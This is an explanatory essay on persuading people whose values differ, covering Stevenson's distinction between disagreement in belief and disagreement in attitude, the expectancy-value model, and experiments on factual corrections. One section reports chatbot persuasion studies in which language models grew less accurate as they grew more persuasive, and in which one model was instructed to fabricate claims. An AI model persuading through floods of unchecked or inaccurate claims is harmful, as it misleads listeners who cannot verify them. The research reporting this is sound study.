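# Persuading People Whose Values Differ: Correcting Beliefs, Appealing to Values, and the Line at Manipulation

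## Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

To persuade someone is to change their mind by communicating with them. How to do this, and whether argument will help, depends on what the two people disagree about. If neighbours quarrel over a new tax because they disagree about what it will do, evidence about its effects can end the quarrel. If they agree about the effects but want different things from a government, the same evidence may change nothing. Most moral and political disputes involve both kinds of disagreement, and the people involved often cannot tell how much of each there is.

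### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is a view about how things are, such as that rents rose last year or that a bridge will hold, and it can be true or false. An attitude is being for or against something, such as a policy, an act or a person. The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson (1908–1979) illustrated the difference with a game of chess in his book *Ethics and Language* (1944), in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. An expert opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker cannot tell from the move alone whether the expert believes it is strong, or knows it is weak and, out of charity, does not want to play a strong one. A change in either the expert's beliefs about the opening or his desire to win could change whether he uses it, even if the other stayed the same.

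Psychologists use "attitude" in much the same way. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes their standard notion as a learned tendency to respond favourably or unfavourably to an object, based on some mixture of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour. In McKenna's example, an owner may like a car because it is reliable, because they enjoy driving it, or because it has taken them to the mountains. A speaker can therefore try to change an attitude by changing the beliefs behind it, but the attitude may also depend on feelings and past behaviour.

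A value, such as fairness or loyalty, is a lasting standard by which a person judges things good or bad. Someone's attitude to a tax bill may last only as long as the bill does, but the concern for the poor that produced that attitude will usually remain and shape their attitudes to other bills.

People care about some things for their own sake, which philosophers call final values, and about others because of what they lead to, which philosophers call instrumental values. For most people, money is an instrumental value and their children's happiness is a final one, though the same thing can be both. In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) imagines a community that admires anyone who is widely read and knows the arts. One member cares about reading and museums only so far as they develop a person's imaginative sensitivity, and he thinks they are unreliable even at that. Reading is an instrumental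 value for him, so it depends on a belief about what reading does. Evidence that reading does nothing for the imagination would give him grounds to stop caring about it, but it would not affect a neighbour who valued reading for its own sake.

### Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement

Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something, the other disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. No outcome can then satisfy both people, as when friends who plan to dine together want different restaurants.

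The requirement that neither side be content to leave the difference alone limits the definitions to active disputes. Stevenson knew that people often do leave their differences alone because they are timid, lack time, or think the other person is too set in their ways. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that he had in mind the difference between being in a state of disagreement, which is possible for strangers on two continents, and having a disagreement, which requires some engagement with each other.

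A disagreement in attitude is easy to confuse with an argument about attitudes, which can be a disagreement in belief. People can hold, in Stevenson's words, "opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds". Similarly, if one person expects most voters to favour a tax and another expects them to reject it, they disagree in belief about other people's attitudes. A vote could settle their argument, and they may both detest the tax.

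Since two people can agree or disagree on each count, there are four combinations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates mainly with a pair of medical researchers:

- They agree in belief and in attitude, and have nothing to argue about.
- They agree in attitude and disagree in belief. Both want to cure a certain disease, but they disagree about whether a proposed treatment would cure it. They may quarrel over whether to use the treatment, but the quarrel comes from their beliefs, and they will spend it discussing evidence.
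- They agree in belief and disagree in attitude. Both think that one treatment would cure one disease and another treatment a different disease. There is money to develop only one of the two, and they disagree about which disease to cure.
- They disagree in both.

Stevenson gives an example of two people who share beliefs but have opposed attitudes. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and does not want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Reading him the injury figures would give him no new reason not to play, unless they showed the game to be more dangerous than the two of them already believed.

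Stevenson's most fully worked-out example, a wage dispute, contains both kinds of disagreement. A union representative argues that a company's workers ought to be paid more, and a company representative replies that they ought to get no more than they do now. They disagree in attitude, since one favors the raise and the other opposes it. They probably also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering on present wages, and whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Stevenson thought nearly all ethical arguments were mixed in this way. He also thought the disagreement in attitude governs the rest of the argument in two respects.

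The disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant. Suppose the company points out that wages fifty years ago were far lower. The union will reply that this is true but irrelevant. According to Stevenson, this is because wage levels under quite different circumstances are unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the raise now. The cost of living and the company's accounts are relevant because beliefs about them might well change somebody's attitude.

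The attitudes also determine when the argument is over. If the company comes to favor the higher wage while still disputing the union's figures on living costs, the union will drop the subject of living costs. If the two sides agree on every figure but the company still opposes the raise, neither will feel that anything is settled. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration, or give up hope of a peaceful settlement.

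Some philosophers would object that people who merely want different things do not disagree. On what Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, call the simple view, people disagree only if their beliefs conflict, so friends who want different restaurants do not disagree unless they hold conflicting beliefs about where they ought to eat. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley reject this view, and they checked it against ordinary usage by giving two hundred people a story about two friends, Buba and Kiki, whose community despises indecision. Both friends think a film and a restaurant would make equally good evenings. Buba arbitrarily picks the film and Kiki the restaurant, and each then refuses to do anything else. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley excluded respondents who had misread the story or who assumed that the friends had come to think one evening better than the other. Of the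 rest, 80 percent said that Buba and Kiki disagree, although the story gives them no conflicting beliefs about which evening would be better. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley admit that a survey about the use of a word cannot prove the simple view mistaken, but they think anyone who wants to overrule that usage should have to justify doing so. For a would-be persuader, the choice of word matters little, because neither friend has made a mistake about the two evenings that the other could correct.

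### Giving reasons and "persuasion"

Stevenson divided the ways of changing attitudes with words into giving reasons and what he called "persuasion". Reasons change attitudes by changing beliefs. In his example, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. The first says, "Garbo is at the Bijou," hoping that the other, who admires Garbo, will then want to come. The other answers that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each offers a fact that the listener can check, hoping it will appeal to an attitude the listener already has.

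Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* defines a reason as any statement about a matter of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected to this very permissive definition. Suppose a man turns against socialised medicine because he would lose his place in his favourite club if he approved of it. Brandt complained that Stevenson's theory makes this thought as relevant to the ethical question as any other. Stevenson replied, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most people would say the man's club ought not to influence his judgment, and that in saying so they would be making an ethical judgment of their own. He saw his task as understanding ethical argument without judging it. The reply is fair, but it means that his account of reasons describes what moves people without settling whether it should.

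Stevenson used "persuasion" to mean changing attitudes through the direct emotional impact of words, without first changing a belief. It works through metaphor, cadence, tone of voice, gesture and rapport with the audience. It can also work by giving a word of praise, such as "culture", a new meaning while keeping its favorable connotation. A speaker can combine persuasion with reasons, as Martin Luther King did in his "I Have a Dream" speech, which described particular injustices and also drew force from repetition.

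Stevenson thought that emotional persuasion was sometimes the only way to settle a disagreement. He imagined two people arguing about a public dole, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold. If they still disagreed after learning everything the dole would lead to, no rational method would bring them together. But the sympathetic one could describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other came to see life differently. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn such influence, and he thought that people's personalities grow only through it.

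Stevenson's use of the word "persuasion" is much narrower than the modern one. McKenna adopts a representative modern definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which counts as persuasion any successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person keeps some measure of freedom. Reasons and emotional appeals both qualify. According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, bioethicists often use the word to mean influence by reason and argument, which is the opposite of Stevenson's sense. From here on, "persuasion" has the broad modern sense, and "rational persuasion" means persuasion by reasons.

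Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*, gave rational persuasion a definition with four conditions. They speak of adopting an "attitude", in a philosophers' sense that takes in beliefs, so "view" is a safer word here. One person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt a view if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the view;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for adopting it;
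3. B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of the above.

A hypnotist fails the second condition, and so does someone who offers a bribe, because a bribe makes a view profitable to hold without supporting it. McKenna illustrates the third with a speaker who argues at length for higher taxes. The listener later does some research and comes to agree because of what they find. The speaker changed the listener's mind but did not rationally persuade them. The fourth condition excludes someone who lets a fact slip and unintentionally changes a bystander's mind.

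Mitchell and Douglas claim only that meeting all four conditions is enough for rational persuasion, and they allow that persuasion may be rational without meeting them all. They are stricter than Stevenson about what counts as a reason. For them, a reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of the view, so a man who gets his friend to drink poison by calling it water has given no reason to drink it. The lie would count as a reason by Stevenson's definition.

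They also count a reason as given only when the speaker states it, which McKenna finds too narrow. A factory farm video with hardly any narration seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming is wrong, and it would lose much of its power if a narrator spelled them out. Even if we don't call the video rational persuasion, a viewer who changes their mind because of what it shows may be responding as rationally as someone who followed an argument.

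An argument can persuade a listener only if the listener accepts its premises. If the listener rejects a premise, the speaker has to support it with something the listener does accept, or find a different argument.

The premise a listener rejects is often one that nobody has stated. One of Stevenson's examples of a reason is the remark that a tax bill will burden the poor heavily while the rich will hardly notice it. A listener can believe this and still see no reason to oppose the bill, because the argument also needs the premise that burdening the poor is bad. *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement* describes an extreme case, an imaginary sceptic who will not accept any argument as rational until someone has given a convincing argument that it is. That second argument then needs a third to support it, and so on. Even a speaker who could go on forever would not convince the sceptic,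 because the two have no common starting point. Ordinary listeners grant far more than this, but they too can remain unconvinced by a good argument. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* notes that a speaker may answer an objection successfully by objective standards and still fail to make the listener believe.

### Would the dispute survive agreement on the facts?

Two people can find out which kind of disagreement they have by asking whether they would still disagree if they agreed on every relevant fact. If not, they had a disagreement in belief. If so, at least part of it is a disagreement in attitude, and probably in the values behind their attitudes.

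People often disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. Suppose a supporter says that it deters murder. We could ask her whether she would still support it if it deterred nobody. If she says no, the dispute with her is about deterrence, and criminologists may be able to help. If she says that murderers deserve to die in any case, her support doesn't depend on the evidence about deterrence.

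Stevenson insisted that two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic, overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social position. He declined to say how often this happens. He thought it useful to assume that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, because people who assume this look for differences in belief that they had missed, but he saw no evidence that the assumption was true.

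In practice the test rarely gives a clear answer. No two people agree about every relevant fact, so each side has to guess how it would judge if they did. Nor can the two sides list the relevant facts in advance, if Stevenson is right that a fact becomes relevant by being likely to change someone's attitude. Attitudes also influence beliefs. For example, people believe that they will win the lottery because they want to win, or that the pub is still open because they want another beer. So a belief that someone gives as the reason for an attitude may be a result of it. If it is, refuting the belief will leave the attitude in place, and the person will find a new belief to support it.

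People also learn facts and values together. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, discusses research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They pointed to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers of the South came from herding peoples, among whom a man known for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. A boy in such a community would have learned together that an unanswered insult invites theft and that a decent man answers insults. His descendants may have kept the standard after they stopped herding, and it is unclear whether they are wrong about a fact or value something that Northerners do not. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have tentatively argued that this disagreement would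 persist even under ideal conditions. Critics reply that people who have never examined their moral views systematically are not yet in ideal conditions, and that the evidence cannot show what they would think if they had.

People can also mistake an instrumental value for a final one. Someone who has long favoured a thing for its effects may stop thinking about those effects and say sincerely that they simply believe in it. Stevenson's community may have come to admire wide reading in this way. Asked whether they would still admire it if it did nothing for the mind, some members would say yes at once, and a few of those might think differently after a week. People also make the opposite error, defending something by its good effects when they would want it without them. A quick answer to the test is therefore weak evidence, and it usually takes several questions of the form "and if that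 were not so?" to find out what a person values for its own sake.

Many philosophers would draw the distinction differently. Stevenson held that to judge an act wrong is, at least in part, to be against it. Moral realists hold that there are objective moral truths, and that a moral judgment is a belief that gets them right or wrong. Tersman gives the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. For a realist, their beliefs cannot both be true, just as they could not if the two disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. On this view, what Stevenson would call a disagreement in attitude is, or at least includes, a disagreement in moral belief, and the important distinction is between moral beliefs and all other beliefs.

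A moral realist can still use the test of agreed facts by adding one word and asking whether the dispute would remain if both sides agreed on every *non-moral* fact. Realists and their opponents can both accept, as Tersman notes, that moral disagreements usually come with clashing desires and often grow out of conflicting non-moral beliefs. The injury figures John's mother cites are no more likely to persuade him if realism is true than if it is false. A realist would add only that, if she and John disagree about whether he ought to play, one of them is mistaken.

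## Showing that a belief is mistaken, and when the judgment follows

Giving a reason, in Stevenson's sense, means trying to change a person's belief in the hope that their attitude will change with it. Often it does, but sometimes the listener accepts the new fact and still judges as before, without having reasoned badly. Psychologists have a simple formula for how beliefs combine into an attitude, and it helps explain why the same fact can change one person's attitude but not another's.

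### The expectancy-value model

The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed this formula, the expectancy-value model, in the 1960s and 1970s. It treats a person's attitude to something as a sum over the consequences they expect it to have. For each consequence, we multiply how far the person believes that the thing will bring it about (b) by how much the person values it (v), and then add up the results:

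attitude = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + ... + bₙvₙ

The person is in favour if the total is positive and against if it is negative. The further the total is from zero, the stronger the attitude.

Suppose a city wants to introduce a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Two residents, A and B, oppose it. Each is thinking about trade in the shops, clean air and people's freedom to move around the city. We can score their beliefs about each of these from -1 (certain that the charge would harm it) to +1 (certain that the charge would help it). A and B have the same beliefs, but A cares most about the shops and B about free movement.

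| Consequence | Belief of both | A's weight | A's result | B's weight | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop trade | -0.6 | 5 | -3.0 | 1 | -0.6 |
| Clean air | +0.5 | 2 | +1.0 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Free movement | -0.4 | 3 | -1.2 | 6 | -2.4 |
| Total | | | -3.2 | | -2.0 |

Suppose that figures from other cities convince both A and B that the charge would do the shops slightly more good than harm. Their belief about trade rises from -0.6 to +0.1, and neither changes a value. A's total rises to +0.3, so A now supports the charge, but B's total rises only to -1.3, so B still opposes it. A was the stronger opponent but was easier to persuade, which a campaigner might not have expected.

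The change in attitude equals the change in belief multiplied by the weight. For A that is 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points, and for B it is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7 points. No evidence about the shops could win B over, because even if B became completely certain that trade would benefit, the total would still be -0.4. Evidence about free movement could, though. If B also learned that faster buses would make up for most of the lost car journeys, and B's belief about movement rose from -0.4 to -0.1, B's total would go from -1.3 to +0.5.

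The expectancy-value model leaves out feelings and past behaviour, which McKenna notes also shape attitudes. Someone who loves driving into town may dislike the charge whatever they expect it to do. McKenna also describes a rival account, the elaboration likelihood model, in which a message's effect depends on how motivated the listener is to assess the merits of the issue and how likely they are to do so. The expectancy-value model has no term for this and assumes that the listener has taken the evidence in.

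The model is also hard to apply to people who object to a thing in itself, such as someone who thinks it wrong to charge people for using a public street, whatever the effects. We could add "an injustice occurs" to the list of consequences and give it a large weight. But if we can add items whenever the sum doesn't match a person's attitude, the model will fit any attitude and explain very little.

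Another problem is that the formula covers only how beliefs affect attitudes, although attitudes also affect beliefs. If a resident's existing dislike of the charge leads them to believe that it will ruin the shops, correcting that belief will not have the effect the formula predicts.

### Changing a firmly held belief

Evidence can change A's mind about the charge only if it first changes A's belief about the shops. Many psychologists have doubted that evidence can change beliefs people are strongly committed to, and conspiracy theories have been a standard example. On their view, people hold such theories because of distrust or to show loyalty to a group, so counterevidence doesn't address why they believe them.

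In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI chatbot then argued against it. Belief fell by far more than it had in most earlier attempts at correction, and the effect was still there two months later. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why by removing possible causes one at a time. They ran two new experiments with American adults, 1,290 in the first and 903 in the second.

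Participants named a theory they found convincing and explained what evidence supported it. An AI model restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had named a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above. The average starting rating was about 81. Participants then talked with the chatbot and rated the same sentence again. The chatbot used a version of GPT-4 in the first study and GPT-5.2 in the second.

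| Study | Condition | What the researchers did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Had the chatbot argue against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| 1 | Just-the-Facts | Told the chatbot to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | No Facts | Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 1 | Concise | Told the chatbot to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
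| 1 | Overt | Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Abstracted Summary | Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| 1 | Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| 2 | Baseline | Repeated the baseline conversation | 14.6 |
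| 2 | Single Message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | Had the chatbot discuss something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Ratings hardly fell in the control group, where people merely talked to a chatbot and then answered the question again. Among the other conditions, only No Facts clearly weakened the effect. Its chatbot still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Nine out of ten of its opening messages expressed sympathy for the participant's feelings and mentioned people hurt by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It was as friendly as the baseline chatbot, by the researchers' coding, but about a third as effective. The Just-the-Facts chatbot was much less friendly than the baseline but worked just as well.

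This is good evidence that the facts and arguments produced most of the effect, but it doesn't show which part of them mattered, because the No Facts instruction removed specific facts, citations and logical rebuttals all at once. The amount of material seems not to have been critical, since the Concise chatbot used about half as many words and a third fewer claims with no measurable loss of effect.

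Telling people about the persuasive aim did not detectably weaken the effect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade openly, but the experiment was too small to rule out some loss. In each comparison with the baseline in Study 1, a difference had to be about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. For the announced aim, the best estimate was a loss of 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. The other null results also leave room for some loss. Costello and colleagues put the probability that each of these variants kept at least half of the baseline effect at 97 percent or more, but that does not show that the changes made no difference. In the second study, the single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the effect, with a range of 58 to 101 percent, so a real conversation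 may well add something.

The researchers also checked whether people were simply deferring to a machine. Combining the new data with the 2024 experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by almost 11 points. They cite a separate experiment in which the dialogues worked about equally well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. The effect was somewhat smaller for theories that people called very important to their view of the world (9.8 points against 14.7 for the rest), though that difference could be due to chance.

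Most people still thought their theory was more likely true than false after the conversation, though they were less confident than before. In the baseline condition of the second study, the average belief afterward was still 66 out of 100. Of the people who began above the midpoint, 23 percent ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent of controls. The participants had also signed up for online surveys, and the most committed believers may not be among them.

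Correcting one belief may not make a person much better at judging the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. Their accuracy was 21 percent higher in sessions where they could discuss the items with a chatbot. In the fourth week, when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was about 15 percent lower than at the start. The sample is small, but the result suggests that participants had learned the chatbot's answers but not how to reach them.

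All these experiments measured beliefs. They show that the first step in the formula is possible even in unpromising cases, but not whether, for example, someone who gives up a theory about a stolen election also thinks better of the politician who won it.

### Facts in arguments about policy

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion measured political attitudes directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

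The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest. Psychologists think well of moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (exchanging personal experiences without judgment), but both did worse than the simplest instruction when chatbots used them. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

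Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, about 0.3 points per additional claim. The strength of this relationship is very uncertain because there were only eight instructions, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the models and their training. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

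So people do change their political attitudes when someone gives them a lot of apparently relevant information, and some of the change lasts. In the first study, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained after a month.

Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it became more persuasive, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, with about 70 percent of its claims accurate.

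The false claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make information up, and its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models seem to have made more mistakes because they were making more claims.

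But this also means that listeners responded to false claims much as they did to true ones. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that an AI system might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI does outdo experts, based on experiments comparing it with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It is less clear how much of this would carry over to everyday life, because participants in such experiments are paid to talk about politics, and most people would not choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about an issue such as rail fares.

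### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Not long ago, many people who followed this research expected corrections to make matters worse. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. In two of five studies, the correction strengthened the false belief among readers whose politics inclined them towards it. In the best-known case, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

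The finding became famous because it seemed to explain why political arguments go so badly, and it implied that facts could not persuade the other side. But other researchers had trouble reproducing it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing many that deeply divided people, and found no cases of backfire, though how far people moved depended on their ideology on about 80 percent of the issues.

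The two pairs of researchers then worked together. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, when people had strong motives to resist facts that hurt their candidate, and they also found no backfire. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, later studied the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that fact-checks changed even Donald Trump supporters' views about claims of election fraud. Backfire now appears to be very rare, so a speaker has little reason to withhold a correction for fear of it.

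### Accepting the correction and keeping the attitude

The 2016 experiments are more interesting for what happened to people's attitudes. In his speech to the Republican convention, Trump had described rising crime. In the first experiment, Nyhan and colleagues gave some participants a news article about the speech and gave others the same article with a fact-check, which cited official statistics showing that violent crime had fallen dramatically since the early 1990s. Two further groups also read a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the figures. In one version, he also said that the FBI, which had supplied them, could not be trusted. A control group read about birdwatching. The experiment used two samples, one of 1,203 participants and one of 2,983.

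Participants rated how they thought crime had changed on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In the first sample, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 if they read the article without a fact-check and 3.31 if they read it with one. Manafort's reply weakened the fact-check's effect only a little. The average was 3.62 when he rejected the figures and 3.65 when he also attacked the FBI. Trump supporters who saw the fact-check rated the article as less fair and less accurate than those who did not, even though their own beliefs about crime had moved towards the fact-check.

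The researchers detected no change in their opinion of Trump. On a five-point scale of favourability, supporters who had read the fact-check rated him 0.10 points lower in one sample and 0.21 points lower in the other, and either difference could be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, and the data from the second sample are compatible with a drop of almost half a point.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to watch the first presidential debate and questioned them as soon as it ended. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of the participants read a correction stating that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs over the past year. Trump supporters again accepted the correction, and their beliefs about unemployment changed at least as much as Clinton supporters' did. Five days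 later, those who had seen the correction were less likely to say that Trump had won the debate, but they liked him about as much as before and were just as likely to vote for him.

The researchers acknowledge, in a passage quoted by the magazine Reason, that they never corrected Hillary Clinton's statements in these experiments, so they cannot say how her supporters would have reacted. They add that Trump was already notorious for exaggeration and that his supporters may have been used to excusing it.

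There is more research on immigration, and its results are similar. Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants in the country. In one study, the average guess was 28 percent of the population when the true figure was 12 percent. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years that tested whether correcting this mistake makes people less hostile to immigration. The researchers gave some people the correct figure, often by asking whether they had heard a news story about it. According to an article by Sides for the political science site Good Authority, in one experiment people's estimates fell by 6 percentage points when they simply saw the figure and by 11 when the researchers explicitly corrected their guess. Their attitudes to immigration did not consistently change.

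Hopkins, Sides and Citrin's 2016 working paper, which covers four of the surveys, shows how misleading a single experiment can be. Respondents rated whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). In 2006, people who had guessed the size of the immigrant population and then seen the correct figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for people who had only guessed, so the correction seemed to have backfired. In 2008, the averages were 3.53 for people who had seen the correct figure and 3.83 for people who had only guessed, so the information seemed to make people less restrictive. The researchers ran two more surveys in 2010 to settle the matter. One suggested that information made people slightly more restrictive and the other showed almost no difference, so a conclusion based on only the first or second survey would probably have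 been mistaken.

Studies also find that climate messages change the belief they address more than they change attitudes to policy. About 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, but most people think the figure is lower. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), researchers gave the correct figure to some of the 10,527 participants. Their estimates of the consensus improved by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) Their own belief in climate change and its human causes rose by at most 0.10 standard deviations, and their worry by about 0.05. Learning the figure had no direct effect on their support for public action.

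Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments of many kinds, with about 76,000 participants, and found the same order, with a smaller effect on policy support than on belief in climate change. The average effect was only 0.08 standard deviations. Voelkel and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about equally well in both parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

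### Why the attitude may not follow

People might accept a correction and keep their attitude for at least three reasons. The fact may never have mattered much to them. It may have mattered, but they had other reasons for the attitude too. Or the belief may have been an excuse for an attitude that came from somewhere else.

The immigration experiments test the first explanation. In the expectancy-value model, the change in attitude depends on both how much the belief changes and how much weight it has. If people oppose immigration partly because they think there are so many immigrants, those who overestimate the number the most should change their attitudes the most when they learn the truth. Hopkins and colleagues divided 671 people into four groups by their first guess, and the correction had no clear effect on any group, including the one that guessed above 35 percent. Beliefs about the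 size of the immigrant population seem to have had almost no weight in people's attitudes.

Other facts about immigration are more persuasive. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, argue that earlier corrections failed because they supplied irrelevant information. When Kustov and Landgrave told Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally, support for more open policies rose. Sides mentions another study in which a package of facts, including how far immigrants integrate economically and learn English, also increased support. We would expect this if people care more about what immigrants do than about how many there are.

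Some evidence points the other way. The Adam Smith Institute's *Maybe arguing about immigration isn't totally hopeless after all*, a post from a British think tank, describes an international survey in which some people saw the true number of immigrants before answering. In Britain, the share who said that there were "too many" was 18 percentage points lower in this group. Perhaps the number matters more for that question, since someone who learns that there are fewer immigrants than they thought has an obvious reason not to say "too many". They may still want the government to admit fewer people in future.

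The model can also explain why corrections change beliefs about the corrected fact more than they change policy views or votes. In the 27-country study, the message had to change what people thought scientists believed, then what they themselves believed, and then what they wanted governments to do. About a fifth of the first change carried over to people's own beliefs (0.10 out of 0.47). If a fifth of that had carried over to policy views, support for action would have risen by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for even a study of this size to detect reliably. Similarly, the correction after the 2016 debate affected opinions about who had won, but not opinions of Trump himself, which depended on many other things.

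Those other sources are the second explanation. Resident B learned that the congestion charge would not hurt the shops but still opposed it out of concern for free movement. B's attitude moved from -2.0 to -1.3, a change that a yes-or-no question would have missed. So we should expect studies with sensitive scales and many participants to find small shifts, as the climate studies do, and smaller studies to find none.

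This may largely explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects while the fact-checking experiments found none. A fact-check contains one or two claims. In the chatbot experiments, each additional claim moved people by an average of 0.3 points out of 100, or about a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale. The 2016 experiments could not have detected an effect ten times as large. The comparison is rough, because the chatbot's claims were arguments for a particular policy, while the fact-checks did not argue against voting for Trump. But a chatbot that makes 25 claims can address several of a person's reasons at once, as a campaigner would have to do with B.

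The third explanation, and the most discouraging for a persuader, is one that Hopkins and colleagues suspect: people who dislike immigration give high estimates because they dislike it. If so, correcting the estimates should not change their attitude. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) also found only a muted effect when they corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants rely on welfare. Their subtitle, "Motivated Reasoning and Shifting Goalposts", suggests that they think people gave up the point about welfare and moved to another objection.

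This explanation doesn't apply to everyone. If people always opposed immigration first and found reasons afterward, the facts about integration and legal barriers should have failed too. Costello and colleagues also tested a version of this explanation for conspiracy theories, in which believers concede that a particular piece of evidence is bad but still believe the theory. In the Abstracted Summary condition, they removed the evidence from the sentence that participants rated. Belief in the theory itself still fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as in the baseline condition.

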